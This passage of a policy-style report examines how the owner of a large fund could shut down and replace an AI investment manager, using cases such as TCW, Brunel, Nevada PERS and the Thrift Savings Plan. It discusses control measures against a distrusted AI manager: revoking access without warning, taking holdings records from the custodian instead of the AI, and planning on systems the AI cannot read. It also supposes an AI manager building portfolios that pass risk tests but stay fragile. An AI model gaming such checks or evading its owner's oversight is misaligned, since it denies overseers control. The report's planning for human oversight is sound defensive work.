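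In this example the fund would have ended up $2.9 million richer if it had kept the old portfolio. The switch cost $2.15 million, and the new portfolio happened to do $0.75 million worse than the old one over those days. The shortfall leaves out the $0.75 million because the transition manager didn't choose the new portfolio.

The measured shortfall depends heavily on when measurement starts. Most of the industry follows the T-Standard, a set of rules that uses the closing price on the day before the transition begins. Cusworth (2015), in *Transition management*, reports that many clients nevertheless ask for trading to begin earlier. Suppose a transition manager has to buy 1,000 shares that cost $100 each. It buys 500 on the day before the official start, at an average of $100.50, and its buying pushes the closing price up to $101. It buys the other 500 the next day at $101.50. It has paid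 an average of $101, 1 percent more than the original price, but the shortfall measured from the closing price is zero. Trading early can still be sensible because it reduces the risk that prices move while the client waits, but the client has to know that the measured shortfall then leaves out part of the cost.

Webster suggests also measuring the event shortfall, which starts when the owner decides to change managers. He cites State Street research that found delays of one to 12 months in 70 percent of US transitions in 2015. The event shortfall would be more useful after an AI manager's shutdown, when much of the loss could occur before anyone trades. If a $2 trillion fund fell 0.2 percent behind its benchmark in the two months before its new manager was ready, the implementation shortfall would not include that $4 billion.

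These costs matter because replacing a manager doesn't reliably raise returns. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) studied the decisions of about 3,400 pension funds and other institutions between 1994 and 2003. The institutions tended to hire managers after very good results, which then didn't continue. When an institution replaced a manager, the fired manager would have done about as well as the new one. Even if a new manager earns 0.1 percentage points a year more than the old one, the owner needs more than four years to recover the cost of a change that takes 0.43 percent of the portfolio.

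An owner should therefore be slow to replace an AI manager over a few poor years. The same finding suggests that replacing it for another reason, such as distrust, wouldn't cost much in future returns. But Goyal and Wahal compared professional managers with each other, and a human team that had not managed money in ten years might do considerably worse.

### What the new team needs from outside the AI manager

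A dismissed investment firm can usually answer questions for weeks after it leaves, but an AI manager that the owner has shut down can't, so the new team can use only what somebody has stored elsewhere.

| What the team needs | Where it should be | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of holdings | With the custodian | The team doesn't know what it can sell |
| Reasons for positions | In dated notes that the owner or custodian stores | The team can't tell a deliberate bet from a mistake |
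| Contracts and promises | Signed copies in the owner's legal department | The fund misses deadlines or pays claims it doesn't owe |
| Access credentials and signing powers | Master accounts that the owner controls | The team can't trade, pay or vote |
| Data licences | In the fund's name, with the right to pass them to a new manager | The team has no prices or index weights |

Owners could easily forget data licences, because these would seem to be the AI manager's responsibility. A fund needs current index weights to work out which holdings to keep, and data providers sell them under contracts that name who may use them. If the licence is held by the company that supplies the AI manager, the fund could lose the data on the day it ends its contract with that company.

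Credentials pose a similar problem if the supplier controls the main account on a trading system, because the owner then needs the supplier's help to lock the supplier out. The owner should create and cancel the AI manager's access itself, and should occasionally cancel some of it to check that this works.

### When the AI manager's records are suspect

If the owner is stopping the AI manager because of lost trust, the order of the first steps changes. Ending trading first would warn the AI manager, so the owner should cancel its authority without notice, preferably while the main markets are closed. The owner should also tell the custodian, banks and brokers to accept instructions only from a new list of people. This is quicker than tracking down every password the AI manager held, and it blocks any that nobody knew about. The same message should cancel standing orders and scheduled payments.

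The team can then rebuild its record of ordinary shares and bonds from the custodian's list. The fund can safely keep these holdings, since a share in a listed company is the same asset whoever chose it. For derivatives, the team can ask each bank for a statement of its open contracts with the fund, as auditors routinely do.

The team can only ask the banks it knows about. If the AI manager signed a contract and didn't record it, the team might hear of it only when the other side asks for money. The team can look for unfamiliar names in the fund's bank statements, but a contract that has involved no payments yet won't appear there. The owner can reduce this risk in advance by limiting the AI manager to an approved list of counterparties and telling those counterparties that unusual contracts need a human signature.

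The team could check the AI manager's reasons for its investments one by one, but it would be simpler to ignore them and treat each large difference from the index as a risk to reduce. This would discard some good ideas. In the worked example, the AI manager beat the index by 0.1 percentage points a year, so ignoring all its reasons would cost about $2 billion a year in lost returns, plus trading costs.

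### TCW's overnight replacement

The best-documented case of an owner replacing a manager it distrusted is that of TCW, a Los Angeles investment firm that managed about $110 billion in 2009. Its investment chief, Jeffrey Gundlach, ran about 60 percent of that money, according to the Los Angeles Times article *TCW chief defends firing of star bond manager*. Marc Stern, the chief executive, believed Gundlach was planning to take TCW's clients to his own firm. Gundlach denied that he had wanted to leave.

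TCW worked in secret for months to buy an entire firm to replace Gundlach, according to International Business Times' report on the later trial, *TCW kept Gundlach in dark before termination*. Stern testified that he feared Gundlach would find out and leave before TCW had anyone else to manage the assets. Accounts differ on when the planning began. Stern told the jury he had no intention of dismissing Gundlach that summer, but Benner (2011), in *TCW fights to keep damning evidence from view*, reported evidence that executives were considering it as early as August.

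On 4 December 2009 TCW signed an agreement to buy Metropolitan West (MetWest), a bond manager with more than 115 employees, and fired Gundlach a few hours later. TCW (2009) announced that day that MetWest's managers were taking over all of its high-grade bond accounts immediately. They had been managing about $30 billion and took on more than $60 billion in addition.

The portfolios therefore had a new manager within a day, but TCW lost many of its staff and clients. Nearly two-thirds of the 65-member bond team joined Gundlach's new firm within weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More brain drain from TCW* (2009). By the end of January, clients had withdrawn $25 billion, more than a fifth of TCW's assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TCW clients pulled $25 billion after firm fired star bond manager* (2010). These clients included pension funds for public employees in Kansas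 and Colorado.

Clients who stayed did reasonably well. The Los Angeles Times' *TCW under pressure to perform after split* reports that TCW's main bond fund earned 6.9 percent in roughly the first half of 2010, beating 85 percent of similar funds, although Gundlach's new fund had done better since it opened in April. In the same article, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar said that TCW could have imploded without MetWest.

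TCW paid about $300 million for MetWest, according to court documents cited in Financial Advisor's *Carlyle Group to Buy TCW From SocGen*. That is roughly 0.45 percent of the assets Gundlach had managed, but TCW also got a successful business for the money. The legal fight added to the cost. In 2011 a jury found that Gundlach and his colleagues had taken trade secrets, but awarded him $66.7 million over his separation from the firm (PLANSPONSOR, *Former TCW Fund Manager Liable for Stealing Trade Secrets*, 2011).

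TCW could do this because a firm that already managed the same kind of assets was for sale. The owner of a $2 trillion fund is unlikely to find one large enough, so it would have to arrange an alternative in advance. It would also find secrecy harder than Stern did, because its staff would be drafting plans and contracts on computers that the AI manager, or another system from the same supplier, might be able to read. An owner that distrusted its AI manager would have to prepare the replacement on separate systems, and few people at the fund might still be used to working that way.

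### Closing a pension pool in 15 months

Local government pension funds in England and Wales invest through shared managers called pools. In April 2025 the government rejected the plans of two of the eight pools, Access and Brunel, and Brunel's ten client funds had to move elsewhere. Brunel cooperated fully, unlike Jeffrey Gundlach, the bond manager TCW fired in 2009.

Brunel Pension Partnership's *Annual Report & Financial Statements 2025* (2026) records that the clients had chosen three different pools by September 2025. One of them, Buckinghamshire Pension Fund, came under its new pool's formal oversight on 1 April 2026 and planned to move its investments by the end of June. According to Brunel's *Forging better futures by investing for a world worth living in*, all £42 billion has moved, and Brunel gave up its regulatory permissions on 1 July. The change took nearly 15 months from the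 government's decision and about nine months from when the clients chose new pools.

Brunel estimated that closing the company would cost £12.5 million: £5 million for staff retention and redundancy, £4.5 million to leave its own pension scheme, and £3 million for ending contracts and other costs. The total is only 0.03 percent of the assets, but it excludes the cost of moving the investments themselves. Stapleton's *Access and Brunel pooling plans rejected by government* reports Access's estimate that merging with another pool would cost it 0.28 to 0.36 percent of its actively managed listed assets, or more than £100 million. Access was arguing against the merger, so its estimate may be high.

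A fund can keep that cost down by selling as little as possible. Avon Pension Fund, another Brunel client, was moving to a pool called LPPI. It planned to use in-kind transfers, re-registration and novation instead of selling its assets and buying them back, according to the minutes in Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Investments / Pooling*. LPPI also required £2.8 million of capital from each of its shareholders.

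Brunel had 74 staff on average in its last full year, and it had to keep enough of them to finish its work while they knew the company was closing. It paid a bonus for staying and counted its dependence on key people among its main risks. Avon's head of pensions expected 12 staff to move to LPPI and 15 to 20 to be made redundant. If a fund shut down its AI manager and hired temporary staff to run the portfolio until a new AI was ready, it would have the same difficulty keeping them until the end.

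The Brunel case is reassuring about the mechanics of a transfer, but it provides little evidence about a sudden takeover. Brunel relied mainly on outside managers, who could keep investing while the organisation above them changed, and the new pools were already managing money.

Sweden also transferred a portfolio to existing managers. At the turn of 2026 it closed AP1, one of the reserve funds behind its state pension, and divided the portfolio between two others, AP3 and AP4. Both already managed large portfolios under the same law, so the state didn't have to build a new team.

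### When the holdings can't move

Daigneau and colleagues note that transition management generally doesn't apply to private assets such as buildings and wind farms. A fund can't quickly sell 5 percent of an office tower to adjust its portfolio, and its partners may have a contractual right to approve a new manager. Under the limits in Norway's mandate, a $2 trillion fund could hold up to $180 billion of such assets.

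The British pools had to hand over assets that were difficult to move, since more than 30 percent of the assets of Brunel's clients were in private markets. Avon's plan required LPPI either to own the assets or to oversee and manage them by 1 April 2026. Avon or its council might therefore remain the legal owner of the assets that were difficult to move, while LPPI made the decisions about them.

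A fund that owned 60 percent of every company in its country would have to treat almost all its assets this way. There would be so few possible buyers that the new manager would have to take over nearly everything the AI manager had held. The handover would give the new manager the power to vote the fund's shares and deal with company boards. If the shares were in the state's name, the state could do this by notifying the national share registry of its new representative. If they were in the name of the AI manager's supplier, the fund would first have to re-register its stake in every company, possibly over the supplier's objections.

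The new manager would also inherit the directors that the AI manager had chosen. Two thousand companies with eight directors each would have 16,000 directors in total. Reviewing each for two hours would take 32,000 hours, or about a year's work for 20 people. If the team started with the 100 largest companies, ten people could review their 800 directors in four weeks. As the controlling shareholder, the fund could usually vote out any director it distrusted, but only as fast as it could find replacements.

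Even if such a handover went badly, the implementation shortfall would be close to zero because the fund would hardly trade. The owner would need other measures, such as how many companies the new manager can cast a valid vote in, how many board seats have no director, and how many companies are waiting for a decision about new capital.

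## Running the fund on simple rules during the takeover

Once a replacement team controls the accounts, it runs the fund in reduced mode, following a few published rules until a full manager is in place. The team keeps the fund's existing investments and pays its obligations. Because it is no longer trying to beat the market, it does not have to manage the portfolio as well as the AI manager did.

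A person should be able to apply the rules with the custodian's records, public prices and a spreadsheet. Publishing the rules lets the ministry and the public check that the team followed them, which matters when the team is new.

### Four rules and the cash they need

The team's first rule could be to sell nothing unless the fund needs cash. The fund in the worked example pays out $60 billion a year. If its $1.4 trillion of shares yield 2 percent and its $600 billion of bonds yield 4 percent, it receives $28 billion in dividends and $24 billion in interest. Maturing bonds would probably cover the other $8 billion, which equals two days of the fund's usual trading.

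The payout rule gives the treasury 3 percent of the fund's value each year. If shares fell by 20 percent, the fund would be worth $1.72 trillion, and a rule based on its current value would cut the monthly payment from $5 billion to $4.3 billion at once. A rule based on the average value over the last 12 quarters would cut the payment to $4.94 billion in the first quarter and spread the rest of the cut over three years.

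The team reinvests any spare money by index weight. Most share indexes weight each company by its market value, the number of shares n times the price p. If the fund owns the same fraction f of every company, the weight of company i in its portfolio is f·nᵢ·pᵢ ÷ Σ f·nⱼ·pⱼ. The f cancels, leaving the index weight, so the team never has to trade because prices change. It has to adjust its holdings only when a company issues or buys back shares, or joins or leaves the index.

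The portfolio a team took over from an AI manager would not be at index weights, so a team that only held it would keep the AI manager's bets. Under the last section's assumptions, moving a tenth of the shares to index weights would take about 70 trading days and cost about $560 million. An owner that expects a new manager within a few months could skip these trades, but one that distrusts the AI manager should at least trim its largest bets.

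The team follows a standing policy when voting on routine shareholder matters such as accounts, auditors and directors' pay. It could hire a voting firm to apply the policy.

### Simple portfolios that large funds already publish

Many large funds already have a simple portfolio on paper, because their owners need a benchmark for the manager's results. Norway's finance ministry sets the benchmark index for its fund. New Zealand's state pension fund uses a Reference Portfolio, which NZ Super Fund's *Passive benchmark* describes as a low-cost, passive portfolio of listed assets, with 80 percent in shares and 20 percent in bonds.

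New Zealand also uses it to decide how to pay for other investments. When the fund buys a forest, it sells enough shares and bonds to keep its total risk stable, according to Investment Magazine's *Global equities drive NZ Super FY24 gain* (2024). A team in reduced mode could reverse this after a forest sale by putting the money back into the index.

In Canada, PSP Investments (2026), which invests for the pensions of federal employees and the armed forces, compares its returns with a Reference Portfolio. The larger Canada Pension Plan (CPP) fund, which held C$863.6 billion at the end of June (CPP Investments, 2026), uses benchmark portfolios that it builds from public indexes.

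The table shows how each fund did against its simple portfolio. The latest year is 2025 for Norway, the year to June 2026 for New Zealand and the year to March 2026 for the Canadian funds.

| Fund | Assets | Fund's return minus simple portfolio's, latest year | Longer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 22,014 billion kroner | −0.28 points | 400–600 billion kroner ahead in total |
| New Zealand | NZ$94.4 billion | −0.10 points | 1.54 points a year ahead over 20 years to June 2024 |
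| Canada, CPP | C$863.6 billion | −5.4 points | 0.7 points a year ahead over ten years |
| Canada, PSP | C$320.6 billion | −5.2 points | C$14.5 billion ahead over ten years |

Norway's long-run figure comes from a finance ministry white paper, as summarised in European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026). The New Zealand figures come from interest.co.nz's *NZ Super Fund rises $9.3b to $94.4b in June year* (2026), Guardians of NZ Super (2026) and NZ Super Fund (2024). The 20-year figure in NZ Super Fund (2024) was provisional.

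All four funds would have earned more last year in their simple portfolios, but all four have gained from active management over longer periods. A takeover is short, so the yearly figures are a better guide to its cost, and they vary a lot. The CPP fund also trailed its benchmark by 1.6 percentage points the year before, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *CPP Investments shifts strategy benchmarks as assets hit $714.4bn in fiscal 2025*.

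These were unusually good years for indexes. CPP Investments attributes most of the benchmark's lead to large technology companies tied to AI, and says its own portfolio is spread more widely to soften a fall in share prices. According to Norges Bank Investment Management, the ten largest shareholdings in Norway's fund in June 2026 were all technology companies, worth about 3,400 billion kroner, or roughly 16 percent of the fund. A government order that stopped every major AI supplier would probably hit these companies' share prices in the same week that it forced the fund into reduced mode. An owner worried about this could choose an index in advance that caps the weight of any one company or industry.

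### Nevada's one or two investment officers

Nevada's public pension fund always runs in something close to reduced mode. It keeps all its listed investments in three index portfolios, which cover large American companies, companies in other rich countries, and US government bonds. It finished switching to index funds by 2014 (Financial History, 2024). The fund held $73.6 billion at the end of March 2026 (Nevada PERS, 2026) and $79 billion by July (Institutional Investor, *Nevada PERS names successor*).

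Nevada PERS's *PERS' Fund Investment Objectives & Policies* (2025) sets targets, excluding private assets and cash, of 41.5 percent in American shares, 17 percent in foreign shares and 41.5 percent in bonds. Staff rebalance only if American shares move outside 39.3 to 45.9 percent, foreign shares move outside 15.3 to 19.2 percent, or bonds fall to 36.5 percent. They then bring everything back to target.

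The March 2026 figures were 41.3, 17.9 and 40.9 percent, so the staff had no trades to make. If the fund started at its targets and bond prices didn't change, all shares would have to fall by about 12 percent before the rules required a trade. Anyone can check this with a calculator in a few minutes.

Nevada PERS has a tiny investment staff. Steve Edmundson, the investment chief from 2012 to 2026, was its only member for years. The Nevada Independent reported that a legislative committee approved a second post, at a base salary of $189,222, when the fund held $54 billion. The fund's *Popular Annual Financial Report* (2025) lists one chief and one deputy.

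In July 2026 Edmundson became head of the whole pension system. Nevada PERS's *Agenda for the Retirement Board Education Session and Board Meeting* (2026) lists his old post as vacant on 16 July. Mackanych's *Nevada PERS appoints Lauren Larson as CIO* (2026) reports that Larson, his deputy, was interim CIO until the board appointed her. For a while, one person may have been the entire investment staff. This is a mild test of a takeover, since Edmundson was still available to answer questions.

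The fund is also cheap to run. Its total costs in 2017 were 0.11 percent of assets, according to *A strategy to believe in* (2017), and it paid one firm $498,000 a year to run an $8 billion index portfolio, which is less than 0.01 percent. Wealth Professional's *CPP Investments crosses $793 billion as fund weathers geopolitical storm* reports that the CPP fund had C$364 million in assets per employee in 2026, which implies about 2,200 staff. Its operating expenses, outside managers' fees and trading costs together came to C$7.2 billion, or about 0.9 percent of its assets.

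Nevada's simple approach has not obviously hurt its returns, which averaged 9.5 percent a year over the ten years to March 2026, against 9.3 percent for its market benchmark. Edmundson reasoned that index funds earn about as much as active funds before fees and considerably more after them.

But Nevada's two officers do not trade, because the policy leaves every transaction to outside firms. The example shows how few people an owner needs to oversee an index fund, not how few can run one. An owner with a similar arrangement would have to check that the outside firms don't depend on the company that supplies its AI manager.

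Size is another problem. Nevada doesn't let any firm run more than 30 percent of the state's assets in index strategies, and it doesn't want its money to make up more than 20 percent of any firm's business in an asset class. Under these limits, a $2 trillion fund would need at least four firms. If each took $350 billion of the fund's shares, each would have to manage at least $1.75 trillion of shares in total, which only a few firms in the world do.

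### Decisions the rules don't cover

Even Nevada leaves part of its fund outside the index rules. In March 2026, specialist managers ran the 12.5 percent it held in private companies and real estate. Private real estate was only 5.5 percent of the fund, against a target of 10 percent, because nobody can buy or sell buildings by index weight. A team in reduced mode can make it a rule to honour existing commitments and make no new ones, but it still has to renew leases, approve repairs and negotiate with lenders.

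Derivatives expire, so the team cannot hold them for long. It could let the currency hedges in the worked example lapse. After a month, the full $200 billion would be exposed, and a 10 percent currency move would gain or lose the fund $20 billion, or 1 percent of its value. Nevada accepts currency risk permanently by tracking an unhedged index for its foreign shares. Replacing each expiring hedge with an identical one is also a simple rule, but it requires working relationships with several banks.

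A standing voting policy can include a rule to oppose any director who missed a quarter of the board's meetings, but the team would have to judge for itself whether a takeover offer is a fair price. If three people each spent a day on each of 20 contested votes a month, the work would take 60 days of staff time, or about three full-time people. A fund with small stakes could abstain from these votes instead.

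Failing companies are harder to handle with simple rules. An index drops a company after its price has fallen, and Nevada gives its managers ten business days to sell. This limits the work, but the fund may sell at the worst moment. A fund that owns the company's bonds may also have to choose between accepting less than it is owed and forcing a bankruptcy, and no index rule covers that choice. A fund that follows an index puts no money into new firms, since they are not yet listed. A fund with small stakes can leave these decisions to other investors during a takeover.

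Foreign governments could also create an emergency. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) cites a government commission's view that a foreign state may be more likely to freeze or confiscate a large sovereign fund's assets than a private investor's. A rule to hold everything would keep the fund invested in that state until it was too late to sell. The owner therefore needs to name someone, probably the minister, who can order an exception to the rule and must publish the reasons.

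### When the fund is most of the market

Norway's fund owns, on average, 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies. When it follows an index, it relies on the judgement of the investors who own the other 98.5 percent and set prices by trading. A national fund that owned 60 percent of the shares in its country's companies would have far fewer investors to rely on.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $50 each, and the fund owns 60 million of them. On a quiet day, other investors trade 40,000 shares, worth about $2 million. If those trades push the price up by 5 percent, the value of the fund's stake rises by $150 million. The payout rule would then pay the treasury an extra $4.5 million a year because of a few small trades, which someone might have made for that purpose. The rule should therefore use the dividends the fund receives, since small trades can't change those.

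The index would also be a poor guide to investment. The AI manager would have done most of the buying for years, so prices would largely reflect its valuations. If the fund owned 60 percent of every company, it would already hold the index and have no reason to trade. Following the index would preserve whatever the AI manager chose last, even if the owner had shut it down because those choices were bad.

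Suppose the team had $20 billion a year to reinvest in proportion to the index. It would buy $2 billion of shares in a company that made up 10 percent of the index and $20 million of shares in one that made up 0.1 percent, whether or not either had a use for more capital. The companies would receive none of this money, because the team would be buying existing shares from other investors. The fund's stake would gradually rise above 60 percent, leaving even fewer outside investors to set prices.

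For new firms, the owner could have the fund match private investment, putting in $1.50 for every $1 on the same terms, so it would supply 60 percent of the new money. The private investors would be risking their own savings, so their judgement would stand in for the AI manager's. A founder could abuse this rule by persuading a friend to invest at an inflated price and secretly returning the money after the fund had matched it. The team would need to cap the fund's investment in each firm and check who the investors were.

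All of this rests on simple arithmetic. No existing fund owns close to 60 percent of a whole market, so nobody has observed how prices would behave.

### A portfolio too complex to hold

Reduced mode works only if people can safely hold what the AI manager bought. This may stop being true as AI managers improve. A capable system might find profits in thousands of linked contracts that no person could follow, even if each one was a sensible addition. The owner might then be unable to run the portfolio at all.

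Some positions are safe only if someone keeps adjusting them. Suppose the AI manager has sold options to buy $10 billion of shares at today's price. At first, the options cost the fund about 50 cents for every dollar those shares gain, so the AI manager holds $5 billion of the shares to offset this. As the price rises, the options cost the fund more for each further dollar of gain, so the AI manager buys more shares.

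If the AI manager stops and shares rise by 10 percent, the options' sensitivity might climb from 0.5 to 0.8, averaging 0.65. The options would cost the fund $650 million, while its $5 billion of shares would gain only $500 million. If shares fell by 10 percent and the sensitivity dropped to 0.2, the fund would gain $350 million on the options and lose $500 million on the shares. Either way, it would lose $150 million because it did not adjust its shareholding as the sensitivity changed.

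The owner can reply that the mandate should forbid any holding that a human team couldn't take over. Nevada's policy comes close to this. It aims for a "simple investment program", lists the securities its managers may buy, and bans borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall) in its share and bond portfolios. Agreements to buy buildings still under construction can't run for more than 18 months and must allow the fund to withdraw if the project is late or over budget.

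A list of permitted holdings is safer than a list of banned ones, since a capable AI manager could find something the owner hadn't thought to ban. But an AI manager allowed to buy only listed shares could still buy shares in a listed fund that uses options and borrowed money. It could also hold ordinary shares in 7,000 companies that together amount to one large bet, for example on low interest rates, even though no single holding looks unusual.

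The mandate should therefore also limit the risk of the portfolio as a whole. For example, it could cap how much the current portfolio would have lost against its benchmark if nobody had touched it for 90 days during past crises, such as the autumn of 2008. Staff would have to calculate this regularly, on software that doesn't come from the AI manager's supplier. The next crisis might not resemble past ones, though, and the AI manager could learn to build portfolios that pass the test but remain fragile in other ways.

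The limit would also cost money. New Zealand expects its active investments to add 0.9 percentage points a year to its return, which would be $18 billion a year on a $2 trillion fund. Norway's 400 to 600 billion kroner, built up over decades, is only 2 to 3 percent of its fund. Much of New Zealand's gain may come from forests and other private assets that people can manage, in which case a ban on complex derivatives alone would cost less than $18 billion. But these figures are for human managers. If an AI manager found most of its extra return in positions that people couldn't follow, the limit would remove most of the reason for hiring it, and the ministry would be under constant pressure to relax the limit.

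A compromise is to let the AI manager hold complex assets up to a small share of the fund. Norway's mandate already sets limits like this for real estate and wind farms. A 2 percent cap would allow $40 billion of complex assets. The AI manager would have to keep them in a separate company with no claim on the rest of the fund, so that the fund could lose at most $40 billion on them. The rest of the portfolio would stay simple enough for people to manage.

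### How long reduced mode can last

Nevada has run its listed investments by index for more than a decade, so a fund could probably hold ordinary shares and bonds this way indefinitely. The parts of the fund that the rules don't cover, and the extra return it gives up, limit how long the whole fund can run on simple rules.

Reduced mode gives the fund time to choose a good manager. Suppose a bad choice would force the $2 trillion fund to change managers again, at a cost of $8.6 billion. If the fund gives up 0.1 points of return a year, each month in reduced mode costs $167 million, so an extra month of searching is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a bad choice by at least 2 percentage points. If the fund gives up New Zealand's 0.9 points, a month costs $1.5 billion and would have to lower the chance by at least 17 points. The actual cost would be lower, because the fund keeps the private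 assets it already has.

The costs also change over time. In the first weeks, the team can leave most of the portfolio alone. After about three months, the split between shares and bonds may need rebalancing, and the AI manager's bets will be out of date, so the team should start moving towards the index. Other traders could use the public rules to trade ahead of the fund, so the rules should fix the target but let the team choose the trading days.

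After a year or so, private assets become the main problem. The fund will have made no new investments, and its partners may have found other investors. Team members who are keen to invest may also start to leave.

Someone also has to keep the index up to date. New Zealand reviews its Reference Portfolio every five years, and recently lowered its expected returns because it thinks global shares are overvalued. Norway's ministry has asked its central bank about the growing concentration of its share index. A fund could therefore stay in reduced mode for several years without reviewing its index, but not indefinitely.

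An owner might also stay in reduced mode because choosing another manager is controversial and the rules seem to be working. To prevent this, the law could end reduced mode after 12 months unless the ministry explains to parliament why it should continue. The ministry could also decide to follow the index permanently, as Nevada does, and hire people to manage the private assets.

Twelve months would be far too long for a fund that owned most of its country's companies, because new firms would run out of money well before then unless the matching rule worked.

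## Who stands by to take over

Reduced mode needs few people, but they must have valid credentials and be able to start within hours. An owner can keep them ready in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the real work these people do before a shutdown.

A cold standby is a replacement that exists only on paper, for example as a signed contract or a list of names. A warm standby has some staff and receives regular copies of the fund's records. A hot standby already does part of the work and takes over by doing more of it. The table compares six arrangements for the worked example. The speeds are estimates, and the shadow team's size is the 164 posts from that example plus the 28 extra people needed to cover the most urgent posts in three shifts.

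| Arrangement | What the owner keeps ready | How fast it can act | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shadow team | 192 people who make every decision on paper | Hours | The owner stops paying for it |
| Small core team | 42 people who can do the most urgent jobs | Hours, but it needs help within three days | Nobody comes to help |
| Human-run share | People who manage part of the fund all the time | Hours for urgent jobs, months for the whole fund | The share leaves out the difficult work |
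| Outside manager on contract | A contract, open accounts and perhaps a slice of the fund | Days with a slice, months without one | Its other clients need it in the same week |
| Register of former staff | Names, contracts and security checks | Days to weeks | People retire or join competitors |
| Second AI | A tested system from another supplier | Minutes to hours | The cause of the first shutdown stops it too |

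### Backup servicers for loans

Lenders and investors in securitisation have used cold, warm and hot standbys for decades. A lender bundles loans, such as car loans, and sells bonds that are repaid from the borrowers' payments. A company called the servicer, often the lender itself, collects the payments and chases late ones. If the servicer goes bankrupt, the borrowers still owe the money but may have nobody to pay, so investors often want a backup servicer.

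A cold backup has agreed to step in but receives little data beforehand, so it may need three months or more to load the loans into its system. A warm backup has already matched the loan file to its own system. It typically receives the file every month, checks that the totals add up, and can usually take over in a month or two. A hot backup keeps a working copy of every account and can start within days.

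Fees vary by contract, but a backup that is readier to take over charges more. A cold backup may earn almost nothing until it is called on, while a warm one often earns a few hundredths of one percent of the loan balance each year. On $1 billion of car loans, 0.03 percent would be $300,000. A hot backup costs more because it duplicates much of the servicer's work. Once a backup takes over, it earns the full servicing fee, which is around 1 percent a year for car loans to reliable borrowers, or $10 million in this example.

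That fee can be too low when a replacement is needed. Conseco Finance, an American company that serviced loans on mobile homes, went bankrupt in December 2002. On many of its loan pools, the servicing fee was only about half a percent, and the servicer was paid after most investors. These terms were too poor to attract a replacement when so many borrowers were behind on their payments. During the bankruptcy, the fee more than doubled and was moved ahead of the investors' payments.

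An outside manager that had promised to run a national fund for an index fund's fee, such as the 0.01 percent Nevada paid, would have reason to back out when it saw thousands of unexplained positions. The owner should agree in advance to pay a higher fee for the first months of a takeover.

Tricolor, an American used-car dealer and lender, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, and a backup servicer took over its loans. Prosecutors later accused its executives of pledging the same loans to more than one lender. If a lender falsifies its records, the monthly file its backup servicer receives will contain the same false data. For the same reason, a standby for an AI manager should get its list of holdings from the custodian and not from the AI.

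Collecting loan payments is more routine than managing a fund, so the times above are probably too short for a fund. The loan cases are better evidence about contracts and records than about timing.

### The Thrift Savings Plan's second manager

The Thrift Savings Plan (TSP), a retirement plan for US federal employees and the armed forces, has a hot standby on the scale of a national fund. The Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board (FRTIB) runs the plan. Most of the money is in four index funds: the C Fund for large American companies, the S Fund for smaller ones, the I Fund for foreign shares and the F Fund for American bonds. The only fund the board's own staff run is the G Fund, which holds US government securities.

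A single outside firm managed the four index funds for more than 30 years. According to *Federal Retirement Thrift*, a profile of the plan, the firm was first Wells Fargo Nikko Investment Advisors, then Barclays Global Investors and then BlackRock. Its name changed because of takeovers, and BlackRock counts the whole period since 1988 as one relationship.

The board did hold competitions. In February 2015 it sought a C Fund manager with at least 15 years' experience running S&P 500 index portfolios, according to Federal News Network's *TSP Board looks for fund manager for C Fund* (2015). Over the previous two years it had sought managers for the other three funds, which BlackRock also managed. In May, the board again chose BlackRock to manage the C Fund's $143.5 billion, according to FedSmith's *FRTIB Selects BlackRock to Manage C Fund* (2015). Each choice may have been right for its fund,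 but together they left all the outside money with one firm.

A review that year flagged this reliance, and the board decided to hire a second manager, which took five years. FRTIB's *Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board Awards the First of Two Fund Manager* (2020) announced a contract with BlackRock in February 2020, and FRTIB's *Federal Retirement Thrift Investment Board Awards the Second of Two Fund Manager* (2020) announced one with State Street, another large American index manager, that October. Each contract covers all four funds for two years, and the board can extend it up to four times, by two years each time.

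Sean McCaffrey, then the plan's chief investment officer, explained the reasons to the board soon afterwards, according to Federal News Network. The consulting firm Aon had warned that trouble at a sole manager could disrupt members' transactions, damage confidence in the plan, or lead to missed dividends, corporate actions or tax reclaims. McCaffrey thought a complete failure was highly unlikely but could imagine a disruption of a few days or even a few weeks.

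BlackRock kept 90 percent of the C Fund and 80 percent of each of the other three. At September 2020 values, State Street's share was about $55 billion of $389 billion, or 14 percent. If either firm can't process transactions for some days, the other handles all of them. If a firm can no longer do the job, the board can give everything to the other without a new tender. The 2015 tender took about three months even though the winner already held the assets, so skipping a tender could save at least that much time in an emergency.

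The handover to State Street seems to have taken well over a year longer than the board had planned. McCaffrey expected to move the first fund in January 2021 and then probably one fund a month, finishing by April. State Street's *FRTIB Investment Manager Annual Service Review* (2025) dates its results from April 2021 for the C Fund, May for the S Fund, June for the F Fund and December 2022 for the I Fund. Some money could have moved earlier, because results may be counted only after a settling-in period. The delay happened even though two of the world's largest index managers were handling ordinary shares and bonds in calm conditions.

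State Street managed $93.4 billion for the plan in June 2025. *Federal Thrift integrates new ex-China index; inspires others* gives the funds' total sizes at about the end of 2024. If the funds grew in line with their markets over the next six months, State Street had just under 10 percent of the C Fund and 19 to 21 percent of the others, so the split had hardly changed. BlackRock still had the larger share in July 2026, according to FRTIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board Members* (2026).

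The board's 2026 budget is $490.3 million, according to those minutes. Record-keeping is the largest expense, but the minutes don't include the cost of the second manager or of most other suppliers. The split has not visibly hurt returns, since State Street's part of the C Fund earned 11.48 percent a year from April 2021 to June 2025, compared with 11.47 percent for the index.

Because State Street manages part of the plan's money, it has also had to keep up with changes in the plan. In 2024 the I Fund moved from an index of 798 companies in 21 developed markets to one of 5,621 companies that also covers 23 emerging markets. BlackRock and State Street each worked out their own transition with the index provider, MSCI. A standby firm that had a contract but managed none of the money would have had to learn the new index during an emergency. State Street also votes the shares it manages and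 files claims for the plan in shareholder lawsuits. It closed 16 of these claims in the first quarter of 2026, and BlackRock closed 23.

However, some old business stayed with BlackRock, because lawsuits often take years and some claims date from before State Street arrived. A fund that has shut down its AI manager would have similar claims, and whoever takes over should have a list of them.

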